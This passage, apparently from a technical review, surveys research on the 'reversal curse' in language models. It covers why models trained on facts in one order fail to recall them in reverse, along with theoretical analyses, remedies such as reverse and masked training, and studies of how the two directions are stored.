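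Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model can use related facts to answer a reversed question. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which is a clue that they are birds. It could then complete "eagles are a type of" without reversing the original statement. Facts on the web usually have many such connections, so models should fail less completely on real questions than on isolated, invented facts. For the same reason, a correct reverse answer about a well-known entity is weak evidence that the model stores the relation in a form it can use in both directions.

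### When the question offers a choice of answers

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found that a model's ability to recall a fact in reverse also depends on whether the question lists possible answers. They finetuned six chat models on Berglund and colleagues' facts, each stated in one order only, then asked each question both in open form and as multiple choice with four options. The results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct are typical. The open scores measure how much of the right answer's wording appears in the reply. Guessing would score 25 per cent on multiple choice.

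| Training order | Question | Open | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name to description | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | Description to name | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | Name to description | 4.9% | 28.1% |
| Description first | Description to name | 86.1% | 31.4% |

When the training facts put the name first, the model could almost never give the name from the description, but its accuracy rose to 78.3 per cent when it was offered four names to choose from. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model understands a name and its description refer to the same person, but has trouble recalling the name unaided. One-way links from names to descriptions could produce the same result, since the model can check each name offered against the description.

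The results for description-first facts are stranger. The model could name the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" when asked an open question, but it did little better than guessing when given four names to choose from. This happened even though the question went from description to name, as the training had, and the options included the right answer.

Lin and colleagues explain this as a bias towards starting from names. They asked four of the finetuned models to write the most relevant fact before choosing an option. In at least 70 per cent of cases, that fact began with a name, even when the training text had always put the description first. In one case, a model stated that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies" and chose him over the correct answer, Uriah Hawthorne. It had apparently started from a name among the options, and training had given it no link from that name to a description.

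The bias was hard to remove. Extending training from 3 to 20 passes over the data left multiple-choice accuracy close to chance. Lin and colleagues also trained models on multiple-choice questions about a separate group of celebrities. The models improved on new questions about that group but not on questions about the original celebrities.

These results fit neither reading well. If the weights stored each relation in a form usable from either end, it shouldn't matter whether the model started from the name or the description. But a simple store of one-way links doesn't explain why a working link fails when the question adds a list of names. Recall depends on the cue as well as the direction of the link, so a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't show that the model lacks the fact.

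### Order effects in human memory

People also find some things harder to recall backwards, such as the alphabet or a poem, but Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in people as extreme as the one in their experiments. For pairs, there may be hardly any effect. Kahana and Caplan (2002), in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists*, report that people who have studied pairs of words can recall either word from the other about equally well. With groups of three words or longer lists, people did better in the forward direction.

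Some of the evidence that people learn pairs in both directions comes from experiments that accidentally trained both directions or showed the two items at the same time. *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* (Navarro and Wasserman, 2025) used matching tasks designed to avoid these problems. In one experiment, people received no backward training and saw the two items with a one-second gap between them, but they still showed clear evidence of learning the pairs in both directions.

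Psychologists have faced a modelling problem similar to the one in language models. A simple learned link from A to B works in only one direction, like the matrix memory of Noroozizadeh and colleagues. *An Autoassociative Neural Network Model of Paired-Associate Learning* describes networks that overcome this by adding a second link from B to A. If the two links are equally strong, the network behaves as if it had stored A and B as parts of a single pattern.

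## Why learning one direction does not teach the other

The one-way link that psychologists had to work around also appears in the simplest possible next-token model, a table of scores. The table W has a row for each token that can come first and a column for each token that can follow it. After token A, the model gives token B the probability

p(B | A) = exp(W[A, B]) / Σ_v exp(W[A, v]),

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. If the training text contains "A then B", the loss is −ln p(B | A), and one gradient step of size η changes the table as follows:

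- W[A, B] rises by η(1 − p(B | A)).
- W[A, v] falls by η p(v | A) for every other token v.
- All the other rows stay the same.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens and all the scores start at zero. Every token then has probability 1/4 and takes 2 bits, whatever came before it. One step with η = 1 on the text "Cruise Pfeiffer" gives these scores in the first two rows:

| First token | Cruise next | Pfeiffer next | Einstein next | Paris next |
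|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Pfeiffer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of Pfeiffer after Cruise is now 0.475, so encoding it takes 1.07 bits. Encoding Cruise after Pfeiffer still takes 2 bits. More training steps on the same text can't change the 2-bit figure, because the loss on that text doesn't depend on any entry in the Pfeiffer row.

If Pfeiffer is followed by Paris in some other text, training on that text raises the score for Paris and lowers every other score in the Pfeiffer row, including the one for Cruise. Examples of other families in both orders don't help, because they train other rows. The table therefore fails in the same way as Coda-Forno and colleagues' model, which was trained on thousands of facts in both orders and still could not reverse a new one.

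### Scores that share weights

A real model computes all its scores from shared weights rather than keeping a separate number for every pair of tokens, so a training step on "A then B" could also change the score for A after B. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* that this side effect is tiny in some simple models.

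Their first model works like the matrix memory of Noroozizadeh and colleagues, except that each token has a random vector with d components. Ignoring the terms for competing tokens, a training step on "x then y" raises the forward score by about η and the reverse score by η(x·y)². The reverse increase averages η/d because random vectors are only nearly at right angles. With 1,000 components, that is about a thousandth of the forward increase.

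In the theorem, the training data contains every pair in both orders except one, which appears only forwards. Let L be the training loss and L_rev the loss on the missing reverse statement. For any ε between 0 and 1, if the vectors have enough components and the starting weights are small, then with high probability

L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

at every time t during training. If ε is 0.01, a model that has cut its training loss to a thousandth of the starting value still has at least 93 per cent of its original reversal loss. A second theorem shows that the training loss can reach any chosen level while the reverse answer still takes within one bit of what a blind guess over the vocabulary would take.

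Zhu, Huang and colleagues then prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences made up of an entity, a relation and another entity. The probability of the forward answer approaches 1, while the probability of the unseen reverse answer never exceeds that of a uniform guess. The proof depends heavily on a simplification that combines several weight matrices into one and treats its entries as separately trainable numbers, all starting at zero. Each entity is a single token, so the prediction depends only on that entity's row. The transformer in the theorem is therefore very close to the table of scores. The theorem for the first model doesn't give each pair its own entry, but it requires the vectors to be nearly at right angles.

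Experiments suggest that the failure doesn't depend on these simplifications. Zhu, Huang and colleagues trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style model on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one order. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than uniform guessing on the 60 reverse-order sentences left out of training. The scores from the first entity to the second were large, while the untrained reverse scores stayed close to zero. The researchers found the same failure with much smaller token vectors, different numbers of layers, several ways of encoding position, and names made of several tokens.

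The same theory predicts that a model that learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" from separate texts won't be able to get from A to C without writing out B first. On this account, training on separate statements doesn't make a model draw the conclusions that follow from them, and the reversal curse is one example of this wider problem.

### Adding statements that contain no new facts

Ma and colleagues dispute that the reversal curse is unavoidable in left-to-right models. They also study a one-layer transformer, but they keep the combined matrix as a product of two matrices, as in a real transformer. If training continues for long enough, gradient descent then moves towards a matrix that gives the right answers and also has a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. This norm tends to be small when the matrix's rows have a lot in common.

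A single married couple, Alice and Bob, is enough to show why this matters. Let the rows of a two-by-two matrix stand for the person in the question and the columns for the person in the answer. If the top row is (a, b) and the bottom row is (c, d), the nuclear norm is

√(a² + b² + c² + d² + 2|ad − bc|).

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" requires a high score from Alice to Bob, represented here by b = 1. The reverse score, from Bob to Alice, is c. With the other two entries at zero, the norm is 1 + |c|, which is smallest when c = 0. Ma and colleagues prove the equivalent for any number of couples. Training on forward facts alone leaves the whole block of reverse weights at zero, so the model gives every possible wife the same score.

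Ma and colleagues then add the statements "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", which they call an identity bridge. These contain no information about who married whom, but they require a = 1 and d = 1. The norm is √5, or about 2.24, if c stays at 0, but it falls to 2 if c rises to 1, because the two rows become identical. The matrix with the smallest norm therefore now includes the reverse link. The corresponding theorem shows that, with the extra statements, the correct reverse answer scores higher than any other.

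In the table of scores, the same statements would have the opposite effect, because training on "Bob is Bob" would lower the score from Bob to Alice. The reverse link appears only because gradient descent on a product of matrices favours a pattern that the rows can share. The relational reading predicts this kind of compression. However, the theorem assumes that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites, so the model already represents them as inverse relations. It also fixes the attention weights instead of training them.

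Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a billion-weight model, on 100 randomly matched couples. Adding the simple statement "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work at all. The model reached 50 per cent accuracy in reverse only after they replaced that statement with "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact six times. In a conference abstract, they give the success rate as 40 per cent.

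The model also learned from the new statements to repeat whatever name the question contained. When asked for Bob's wife, it often answered Bob. Accuracy also depended heavily on the length of the names, falling from nearly 100 per cent when the "names" were one-token numbers to 10 per cent for three-token names. Ma and colleagues note that Wang and Sun, who attribute the curse to inconsistent and entangled representations of concepts, also found that shorter names were easier.

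Even so, getting half of 100 couples right is far above chance. The model was an ordinary left-to-right transformer trained with the ordinary loss, and none of its training statements required it to predict Alice's name from Bob's. Left-to-right prediction therefore doesn't make the failure inevitable, though the failure seems to be the normal result of training on facts in one order.

### Training a model to predict in other orders

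The more common remedy is to change what the model has to predict. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, start from the chain rule of probability, which gives two equivalent ways to write the probability of a pair:

p(A, B) = p(A) p(B | A) = p(B) p(A | B).

A perfect model needs the same number of bits to encode a child and their mother in either order. With a million equally common children, each with a different mother, that is about 20 bits. A model that has learned only to predict the mother from the child needs about 40 bits when the mother comes first. Kitouni and colleagues define the factorization curse as this failure to fit the same distribution when the prediction order changes. The tokens in a text of length D can be predicted in D! orders, and next-token training uses one of them.

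In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the training objective causes the failure. They used GLM, a family of models that can learn either by next-token prediction or by filling in blanks using the text on both sides. They finetuned the same models with each objective on the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues, with the name always before the description. GLM-2B named none of the celebrities from their descriptions after next-token training, but 88 per cent after training on blanks. Lv and colleagues also adapted two Llama models to a similar objective, which raised their reverse accuracy from zero to about 70 per cent. The Llama models still wrote from left to right at test time.

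The method helped much less with facts stated with the description first. The models gave the right description a higher probability when asked about the name, but they still rarely produced it exactly.

#### Reversing the training text

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, kept next-token prediction but changed the training text. They trained models on each document twice, once as written and once in reverse order. If a sentence names Cruise before his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the reversed copy puts her name first, so the model has to predict his name after hers.

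The reversal has to leave names intact. In a test with invented codes as names, reversing the text word by word gave 95.8 per cent accuracy for two-word names but only 2 per cent for five-word names. Keeping the words within each name in their normal order gave 100 per cent for both. Cutting the text into random segments and reversing their order also worked, as long as a segment could hold a whole name.

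With this method, a 7-billion-weight model could also reverse facts that had appeared with the description first. It gave the right description 70 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent after ordinary finetuning. When only names were kept intact, it was right just 6 per cent of the time, presumably because the descriptions were still broken up.

Training on reversed text can leave gaps because the model learns the facts in the exact order the text presents them. After reverse training on invented biographies, a model's accuracy at naming a person rose from zero to 99 per cent when it was given all six attributes, but stayed at zero when it was given only the birth date. The reversed biographies put the name after all the attributes, so the model had learned to predict the name from the whole set.

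The gains on real facts were much smaller. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion weights and asked them to name a celebrity from one of the celebrity's parents. A model trained on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text was right 0.9 per cent of the time. A model trained on half as much text, both forwards and reversed, was right 3.6 per cent of the time. With ten attempts per question, these scores rose to 3.9 and 10.4 per cent. The models were also poor at naming a parent from the celebrity, so lack of knowledge probably limited them as much as direction did.

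#### Hiding part of the text

In another approach, Kitouni and colleagues trained a model to restore randomly hidden tokens, varying the share hidden from almost none to almost all. A fixed share works badly because the model may rarely have to produce a whole name with none of it visible. On a task that matched keys with values, next-token training gave 100 per cent accuracy forwards and zero backwards. Hiding a fixed share gave about 21 per cent in both directions, and varying the share gave 100 per cent in both.

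A model could pass such a test by treating every relation as if it worked both ways. Kitouni and colleagues checked for this with chains in which A leads to B and B leads to C. A model that swapped the two sides of a statement might answer C when asked what leads to B. The model trained with varying shares made no such errors.

Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in a row of blanks over several steps, use nearly the same objective. Their milder reversal curse is usually explained by their learning to use the words on both sides of a blank, but Jeon and colleagues point out that this explanation is incomplete. If the training text puts Cruise before Pfeiffer, the model learns to fill a blank to the left of Pfeiffer. The reverse question has the blank to her right, an arrangement that was not in the training text.

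Their theory, for a model with one layer, splits the evidence for an answer into two parts. When Pfeiffer's name appears near a blank, its contribution to the score for Cruise is

α × Y(Pfeiffer → Cruise),

where Y is the stored strength of the link and α is the attention that the blank pays to Pfeiffer. Most current models encode position in a way that affects α but not Y. Training with the blank on the left raises Y, and a question with the blank on the right can then use the same stored link, provided that the blank still attends to Pfeiffer.

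Jeon and colleagues tested the theory by changing how the model encodes position. In sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 11.5 per cent when position was mixed into the stored content. It rose to 43.1 per cent with rotary encoding, which most current models use, and to 99.8 per cent with a simpler method that only adjusts attention according to distance. In LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, the probability of the correct reverse answer rose steadily during training on forward facts but stayed below that of the forward answer. These results support the theory, although its proofs cover only one layer and, for rotary encoding, rely on an idealised assumption about attention.

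The link in this theory still runs in one direction. Predicting Pfeiffer from Cruise uses Y(Cruise → Pfeiffer), a different entry from the one used to predict Cruise from Pfeiffer. The model shares storage between positions of the blank, but not between the two directions of a fact.

The table compares next-token training with the alternatives. All the facts in it were stated in one order.

| Study and model | Change | Reverse accuracy | Forward accuracy |
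|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, GLM-2B | Filling in blanks | 0% → 88% | 69% → 72% |
| Lv and colleagues, GLM-10B | Filling in blanks | 0% → 74% | 72% → 63% |
| Lv and colleagues, Llama-7B | Filling in blanks | 0% → 68% | 67% → 70% |
| Golovneva and colleagues, Llama-2 7B | Reversed segments | 0% → 99% | 80% → 78% |
| Kitouni and colleagues, 10,000 biographies | Varying share hidden | 0% → 68% | 100% → 100% |
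| Kitouni and colleagues, Wikipedia passages | Varying share hidden | 4.3% → 7.9% | 14% → 11% |
| Jeon and colleagues, one layer, ten tokens | Masked diffusion | 0% → 43% | 99.8% → 99.3% |

### Text that returns to its starting point

Ordinary text sometimes supplies the missing direction. A page that mentions Cruise, then his mother, then Cruise again trains the model in both directions. In *RECALL*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2025) call such a repeated word or phrase a cycle token, because it leads from a later part of the text back to an earlier one.

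A two-layer transformer trained on sequences such as 79, 155, 264, 79 could get from 264 back to 155 by first producing 79, which had followed 264 at the end of the sequence and preceded 155 at the start. This worked even with dozens of other tokens in between, and in some versions it worked across separate training sequences. It failed when 264 and 79 were followed by a different number elsewhere in the training data, because the model produced that number instead. When a token in the cycle had several possible continuations, the model picked among them about evenly, so with four candidates it was right about a quarter of the time.

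Famous texts contain many such repetitions. The phrase "Star-Spangled Banner" appears 73 times in the Wikipedia article on the US anthem. GPT-4 could give the line that follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there", but when asked for the preceding line, it gave a wrong one. Nwadike and colleagues avoided this error by first asking the model for the lines around the given line, then asking it to pick out the preceding line from its own reply. This worked for all the well-known poems, songs and speeches they tested with GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B.

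The prompting result doesn't show that cycle tokens were responsible, because a model could recite the passage from the beginning and find the line in its reply. Nwadike and colleagues acknowledge that tracing a model's recall to particular repetitions would need further work. In *Overcoming the 'reversal curse' in LLMs with ReCall* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the university where several of them work, Nwadike says the method depends on the training text containing such repetitions and on a prompt that makes the model use them.

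Repetition of this kind also connects the reversal curse to rarity. Golovneva and colleagues note that a fact stated only once appears in only one order. If each mention were equally likely to use either order, ten mentions of a fact would all use the same order only 0.2 per cent of the time. But if 95 per cent of mentions put the more famous person first, all ten would do so about 60 per cent of the time. Rare facts about a famous person's relatives should therefore be especially hard to reverse, even for a model that has stored them well.

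### Why a shortage of capacity is not the cause

The experiment by Lv and colleagues gives the clearest evidence about capacity because it compares the same pretrained models on the same facts. Changing the training objective raised GLM-2B's reverse accuracy from zero to 88 per cent without adding any weights, so the original failure can't have come from a lack of capacity. Its forward accuracy also rose slightly, so the reverse answers did not displace the forward ones. Forward accuracy fell in GLM-10B, but a model with 10 billion weights has ample capacity for facts about a few dozen invented celebrities.

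A model that is good at recalling B from A also has the information it needs to find A from B, since it can check candidates one by one. By Bayes' rule, the best candidate is the A with the highest value of p(B | A) p(A), and a left-to-right model can calculate both terms. The difficulty, as Nwadike and colleagues point out, is that the model has to try every possible A. Next-token training does not give it a direct way to get from B to A.

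Model size affects the reversal curse differently from the loss of rare facts described earlier. Larger models begin to store facts at lower frequencies, as we would expect if memory were the limit. Lv and colleagues tested two sizes of GLM and two sizes of Llama after ordinary training on facts stated in one order, and all four models had zero accuracy in the reverse order. A larger model should therefore recall more rare facts but still fail to reverse the ones it has seen in only one order.

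Capacity could still limit how many facts a repaired model can reverse. In the Wikipedia test by Kitouni and colleagues, the model gained 3.6 percentage points in reverse and lost 3 points forwards, so its combined score barely changed. A model with a fixed capacity shared between the two directions would show the same pattern. Kitouni and colleagues suggest instead that the new objective is harder to learn. Their models had 100 million weights, and comparing models of several sizes would help decide between these explanations.

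A repaired model may store a fact as two one-way links rather than one shared record. Filling in blanks and reversing the text both make the model practise predicting A from B, so it could pass the tests by learning that second link separately. A small experiment by Nwadike and colleagues points this way. A transformer answered all the held-out reverse questions correctly when every forward fact also had a reversed copy, but it scored zero when only half of the facts had one, so the copies had not taught it a general rule for reversing facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues likewise found that reverse accuracy fell to zero when masked training never hid the first entity, and they saw little sign of a single shared record in the models that succeeded.

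The identity bridge is the main exception, since none of its training statements require the model to predict Alice given Bob. In Ma and colleagues' theorem, the reverse link comes from a pattern that the two directions share. Their tests of the Llama model measured only its answers, so they don't show whether the same thing happened in Llama.

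## Whether the two directions are stored once or twice

A repaired model that answers in both directions could be using one shared record or two separate links. These need different amounts of memory, and a small example with made-up numbers shows how different.

Suppose a model already knows 1,024 names and 1,024 descriptions and only has to learn which name goes with which description. There are 1,024! possible pairings, so specifying the right one takes log2(1,024!) bits, which is about 8,769 bits in total or 8.6 per pair. Once a table lists the description for each name, a reverse table listing the name for each description adds no information, because it can be derived from the first.

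Reading a forward table backwards takes a search, however. The table has one row per name, and each row holds the 10-bit number of a description. Finding a name's description takes one step, but finding the name for a description means checking rows until that description turns up, which takes about 512 steps on average. Adding a second table, ordered by description, reduces this to one step but doubles the storage from 10,240 bits to 20,480.

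Munro, Raman and colleagues (2011), in *Succinct Representations of Permutations and Functions*, describe a more compact way to support look-ups in both directions. If the names and descriptions are both numbered from 0 to 1,023, each description number in the table is also a row number. A reverse look-up starts at the row with the description's number and follows the entries from row to row until it reaches the one containing that number, which is the name's row. This can take many steps, so Munro and colleagues add shortcuts that jump back t steps, which limits a reverse look-up to t + 1 steps. With a shortcut every eight rows, the limit is nine steps, and the shortcuts add roughly 1,800 bits, less than a fifth of the table's size.

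An efficient relational code would therefore store the pairing once, perhaps with a small index, while a system of directional links stores it twice. But a transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it can't run a long search before it starts to answer. It needs either two links or a form of storage that it can read in both directions. The matrix memory described earlier could be read this way, because swapping the matrix's rows and columns turns the link from Cruise to Pfeiffer into a link from Pfeiffer to Cruise. The difficulty is getting the model to use the same matrix in both directions.

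### Memorising facts forwards, in reverse and both

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of how much capacity the two directions take, in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on facts from a table of ten million real companies. For a forward fact, the model had to produce a company's legal representative, credit number or registration number from its name; for a reverse fact, it had to produce the name from one of these. The larger of the two models in this test had 41 million parameters and learned 200,000 facts in each direction. It trained on them for 1,000 passes, by which time learning had almost stopped.

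One group of models learned a single direction, and another learned both directions of the same facts. A third learned forward facts about some companies and reverse facts about others. The second and third groups had to learn the same number of statements, but only the second group's statements repeated information. If models shared storage between directions, the second group should therefore have done better than the third.

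The two groups recalled about the same share of their facts, which was less than half the share that models recalled after learning one direction alone. Since the number of facts had only doubled, models that learned both directions gave fewer correct answers in total than models that learned one. The two directions seem to have taken up separate space and also interfered with each other.

This result addresses a limitation of Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiment with thousands of two-way facts, in which the model probably had room to store everything twice. Lu and colleagues' models recalled less than half of the facts they were trained on, so they were short of space, but they lost facts instead of merging the two directions.

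However, the possible saving was smaller than in the example with 1,024 names. In that example the model already had both lists, whereas here it had to produce each company name and number in full. A shared record still has to hold the contents of both, so it saves only the bits needed to store the pairing a second time, about 16 per company for 200,000 companies. If a name and a number each contained 40 bits, two separate entries would take 80 bits and a perfect shared record would take 64. A saving of a fifth should be noticeable in the comparison, but a partial saving might not be.

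Extra wordings reduced recall much less than an extra direction did. When Lu and colleagues stated the same facts in up to 32 ways, all in the forward direction, the share recalled never fell below about 75 per cent of its original level. The models could therefore use one stored fact for many sentences, as long as every sentence started from the company.

### Related facts about one subject

The models did save space on some related facts. For example, a company's type largely determines its type code, and models that learned both attributes of the same companies recalled a larger share of the facts than models that learned either attribute alone. When the two attributes were unrelated, learning both lowered the share.

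The structured version of Wang, Xu and Guo's bound, in which one base fact answers several questions, allows this kind of saving. But this test differs from the reversal test in more than direction. A short list of types and codes covers every company, so the model can learn a rule with a few entries and apply it hundreds of thousands of times. No such rule leads from a credit number to a company, because each number belongs to only one company.

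Lu and colleagues also tested facts that follow from two other facts. The models learned the longitudes or founding dates of individual companies, along with the differences between pairs of companies. The models again did about as well when the differences followed from facts they were learning as when the differences concerned other companies. Lu and colleagues conclude that models store redundant facts together only if they have the same direction and structure.

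The test with differences is weaker evidence about storage than the reversal test. To work out a difference in longitude, the model would have to recall two long decimals and subtract one from the other before writing anything. The model had only three layers, so memorising each difference separately may have been the only method it could learn.

### Savings that appear with better training

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) found that the saving from symmetric facts depends on how well researchers tune the training. They looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise a set of invented facts without error. In one dataset, every relation was symmetric, like "sibling", and every fact appeared in both directions, so the dataset contained about half as much information as the same number of random facts.

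Basareh and colleagues first tuned only the learning rate and batch size, which they say is all that earlier work tuned, and symmetric facts needed as wide a model as random facts. When they also tuned the learning-rate schedule and weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, symmetric facts needed a narrower model than random facts in every dataset of 360 facts or more. Facts that followed from two others also needed less space.

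Lu and colleagues' result may therefore reflect how their models were trained more than what a transformer can store. But Lu and colleagues' training was closer to ordinary practice, because Basareh and colleagues showed the model every fact at every step, up to 40,000 times, and most facts on the web appear far less often.

Their setting also made two-way storage easier. Each entity was a single token, and the model used the same vector to read it and to predict it. A symmetric relation also doesn't need a separate inverse, whereas "mother" needs one such as "son". The experiment shows only that a model can store both directions with little extra capacity when it trains on both. It doesn't test whether a model can produce a reverse fact it never saw.

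In the same experiments, the largest dataset had 49,920 random facts, which contain about 700,000 bits. The smallest model that memorised them had only 4,617 weights outside its table of token vectors, so at any plausible number of bits per weight, nearly all the information must have been in the vectors. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) supports this. To memorise 16 relations, a model with fixed random vectors needed a width of at least 512, while one with trainable vectors needed 128. In these small models, learning a fact seems to consist largely of changing the vectors of the entities involved.

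### Looking for a shared record after masked training

Training a model to restore hidden words makes it much better at reversal, as the previous section described. Coda-Forno and colleagues examined whether this training also leads the model to store each fact once. They used four sets of invented facts. The celebrities came from Berglund and colleagues, and the other three sets came from Lampinen and colleagues: the two-way facts about 1,000 entities, the nonsense comparisons and the category hierarchy.

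They compared two kinds of masked training. In masked language modelling, the model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. The other method shows a left-to-right model a copy of each statement with some words hidden and trains it to write out the full statement. They trained new models on the facts about 1,000 entities and used pretrained ones for the rest, BERT-Large for the first method and Gemma-3 4B for the second. Ordinary next-token training gave reverse accuracy near zero. The table shows the results of masked training for the three datasets that allowed a further test, in which training never hid the first entity.

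| Facts | Masked language modelling | Left-to-right with masked copies | First entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 entities, 20 relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the last column, the models still practised restoring the relation and the second entity, with the first entity in view. They therefore needed to practise producing the first entity from the rest of the statement, not just to see both entities together. We would expect this if each direction needs its own link, but a model that stores the fact as a single record might also need to practise reading it from each end.

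Coda-Forno and colleagues then varied which parts of the statements training could hide. With the left-to-right method, hiding the first entity some of the time was nearly always enough to produce some correct reverse answers. Masked language modelling worked reliably only when training hid both entities at different times. The simplest version of the two-link account doesn't explain this, because training a model to predict the first entity from the second should be enough to form the reverse link.

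They looked for a shared record directly by comparing activity in the models' feed-forward layers as the models gave their answers. They measured cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors, and averaged it over 20 facts. With both methods, a fact and its reverse produced activity that was far apart. In the masked language model, the reverse looked about as distant as an unrelated fact.

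The activity for a fact and its reversal can be far apart and still be consistently related, for instance if reversing a fact always shifts the activity in a similar direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the activity for each reversed fact from the activity for the original, then trained a linear classifier to distinguish these differences from the differences between two separate facts. For the left-to-right method, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. For masked language modelling, it mostly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same first entity.

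They conclude that both methods probably store the two directions as separate entries. They also note that their classifier could detect only linear structure, so the models might contain a more complicated rule for reversing facts.

The distances are also weak evidence because the activity was recorded as the models answered, and the two questions have different answers. A program that looked up both answers in one family tree would also be in different states when it was about to print "Cruise" and "Pfeiffer". The two analyses also disagree about how the models organise facts. The distances suggest that the left-to-right model grouped facts about the same first entity more closely, but the classifier results suggest that the masked language model did. The zeros in the last column of the table are therefore the most reliable part of the study, and they concern what a model must be trained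 to do rather than where it stores what it learns.

### When an entity is a subject and when it is an answer

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose a reason why the two directions stay separate. A transformer identifies the subject of a sentence in its lower layers, after processing the whole name, and forms the answer in its upper layers, just before outputting it. Tom Cruise as a subject and Tom Cruise as an answer can therefore be two different vectors in two parts of the network, and ordinary training does little to connect them. Wang and Sun call this inconsistency and treat it as a case of the binding problem, the question in cognitive science and neuroscience of how a brain joins scattered information into a single concept.

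In the first experiment, each entity and relation had its own trainable vector instead of a name, and a standard transformer predicted the object of a fact from its subject and relation. The training data included both directions of every fact about one set of entities, but only one direction of each fact about a second set. The test covered the missing directions. The score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a model that always ranks it first scores 1 and one that always ranks it second scores 0.5. Models with 1 to 18 layers scored between 0.81 and 0.98.

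Left-to-right prediction of concepts can therefore teach a model to reverse new facts. The model of Coda-Forno and colleagues was also trained on thousands of two-way facts, but it scored near zero on new ones. Some of the difference may arise because Wang and Sun used more entities, trained for three million steps and reported the best score reached at any point.

Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token. Standard transformers scored 0.0 per cent in reverse, whatever their depth. Using the same vectors for reading and writing tokens made no difference, because a single token no longer stood for a single entity.

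#### Names that interfere with each other

Overlapping names cause a further problem, which Wang and Sun call entanglement. A model computes an entity's vector from its name using weights that other names share, so training on one entity also moves others. Suppose the names of entities a and b activate the units of a layer with strengths α and β. If L is the loss, one training step of size η changes the vector for a by

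Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b.

The first term is the change that would reduce the loss on a. The second is a change meant for b, and its size depends on how much the two names' activity overlaps. If both activity patterns have length 1 and overlap by 0.5, half of every change meant for Tom Smith also reaches Tom Stone. The effect builds up over several layers.

#### A design that predicts concepts

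To address inconsistency, Wang and Sun used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an internal representation instead of the next token. The lower layers turn each name into a vector. The upper layers are trained to predict the vector that the lower layers produce for the answer's name and to distinguish it from the other vectors in the same batch. An entity has the same vector whether it is the subject or the answer.

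This model could reverse facts that it had seen in only one direction. Its training data included both directions of facts about other entities, but no reversed copies of the test facts. Performance was lower in deeper models and when more entities shared each name token. With 20 entities per token, some of the deeper models scored close to zero.

Increasing the width from 768 to 1,280 helped only a little. Replacing the name-reading layers with a memory layer, which activates only a few of a very large number of units, helped much more. The wider layers and the memory layer had almost the same number of weights, about 61 million each, so the improvement didn't come from extra capacity. In a standard transformer, the inconsistency remained even with the memory layer.

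Wang and Sun acknowledge that their design relies on a good deal of human help. They had to specify where each concept appeared in the text. The memory layer is also designed on the assumption that each name belongs to one concept, but real entities have nicknames and different people can share a name.

Wang and Sun's account may also explain the identity bridge of Ma and colleagues. Training on the statement "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice" teaches a model to connect a name it reads with the same name given as an answer, which is the connection that Wang and Sun say is missing.

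Success on reversed questions shows that training on one direction also taught the model the other. It doesn't show that the model used less memory, since a single training step could strengthen two separate links. Wang and Sun didn't measure how many facts their model could hold, so their results explain how a two-way memory could form but not how much memory it would use.

### Changing a fact in one direction

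Editing is another way to look for a shared record. If a model stores a fact once, changing the answer in one direction should also change it in the other. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that an edit to a left-to-right model can succeed in the forward direction and leave the reverse answer unchanged. In diffusion models, too, an edit made for one question may not take effect when the question is reversed. The paper's remedy adds two entries, one for each side of the statement.

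Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) report an exception in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*. They trained 27 transformers, each with 206 million parameters, on facts about 1,000 invented families of ten people, varying the amount of weight decay. For half the families, the training text named each parent's sons and daughters but left out every statement of who someone's father or mother was. They then tested the models on the missing statements. All the models trained with little weight decay failed. Some of those trained with more reached nearly perfect accuracy while others failed, depending on the random starting point.

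They compared a successful model with a failed one by fitting a matrix M for each relation, so that the score

f(s, o) = sᵀ M o

was near 1 if the relation held between the people with vectors s and o, and near 0 otherwise. This has the same form as the matrix memory. In the middle layers of the successful model, the fitted matrices picked the right person more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with about a third for guessing within the family. In the failed model, they stayed close to guessing.

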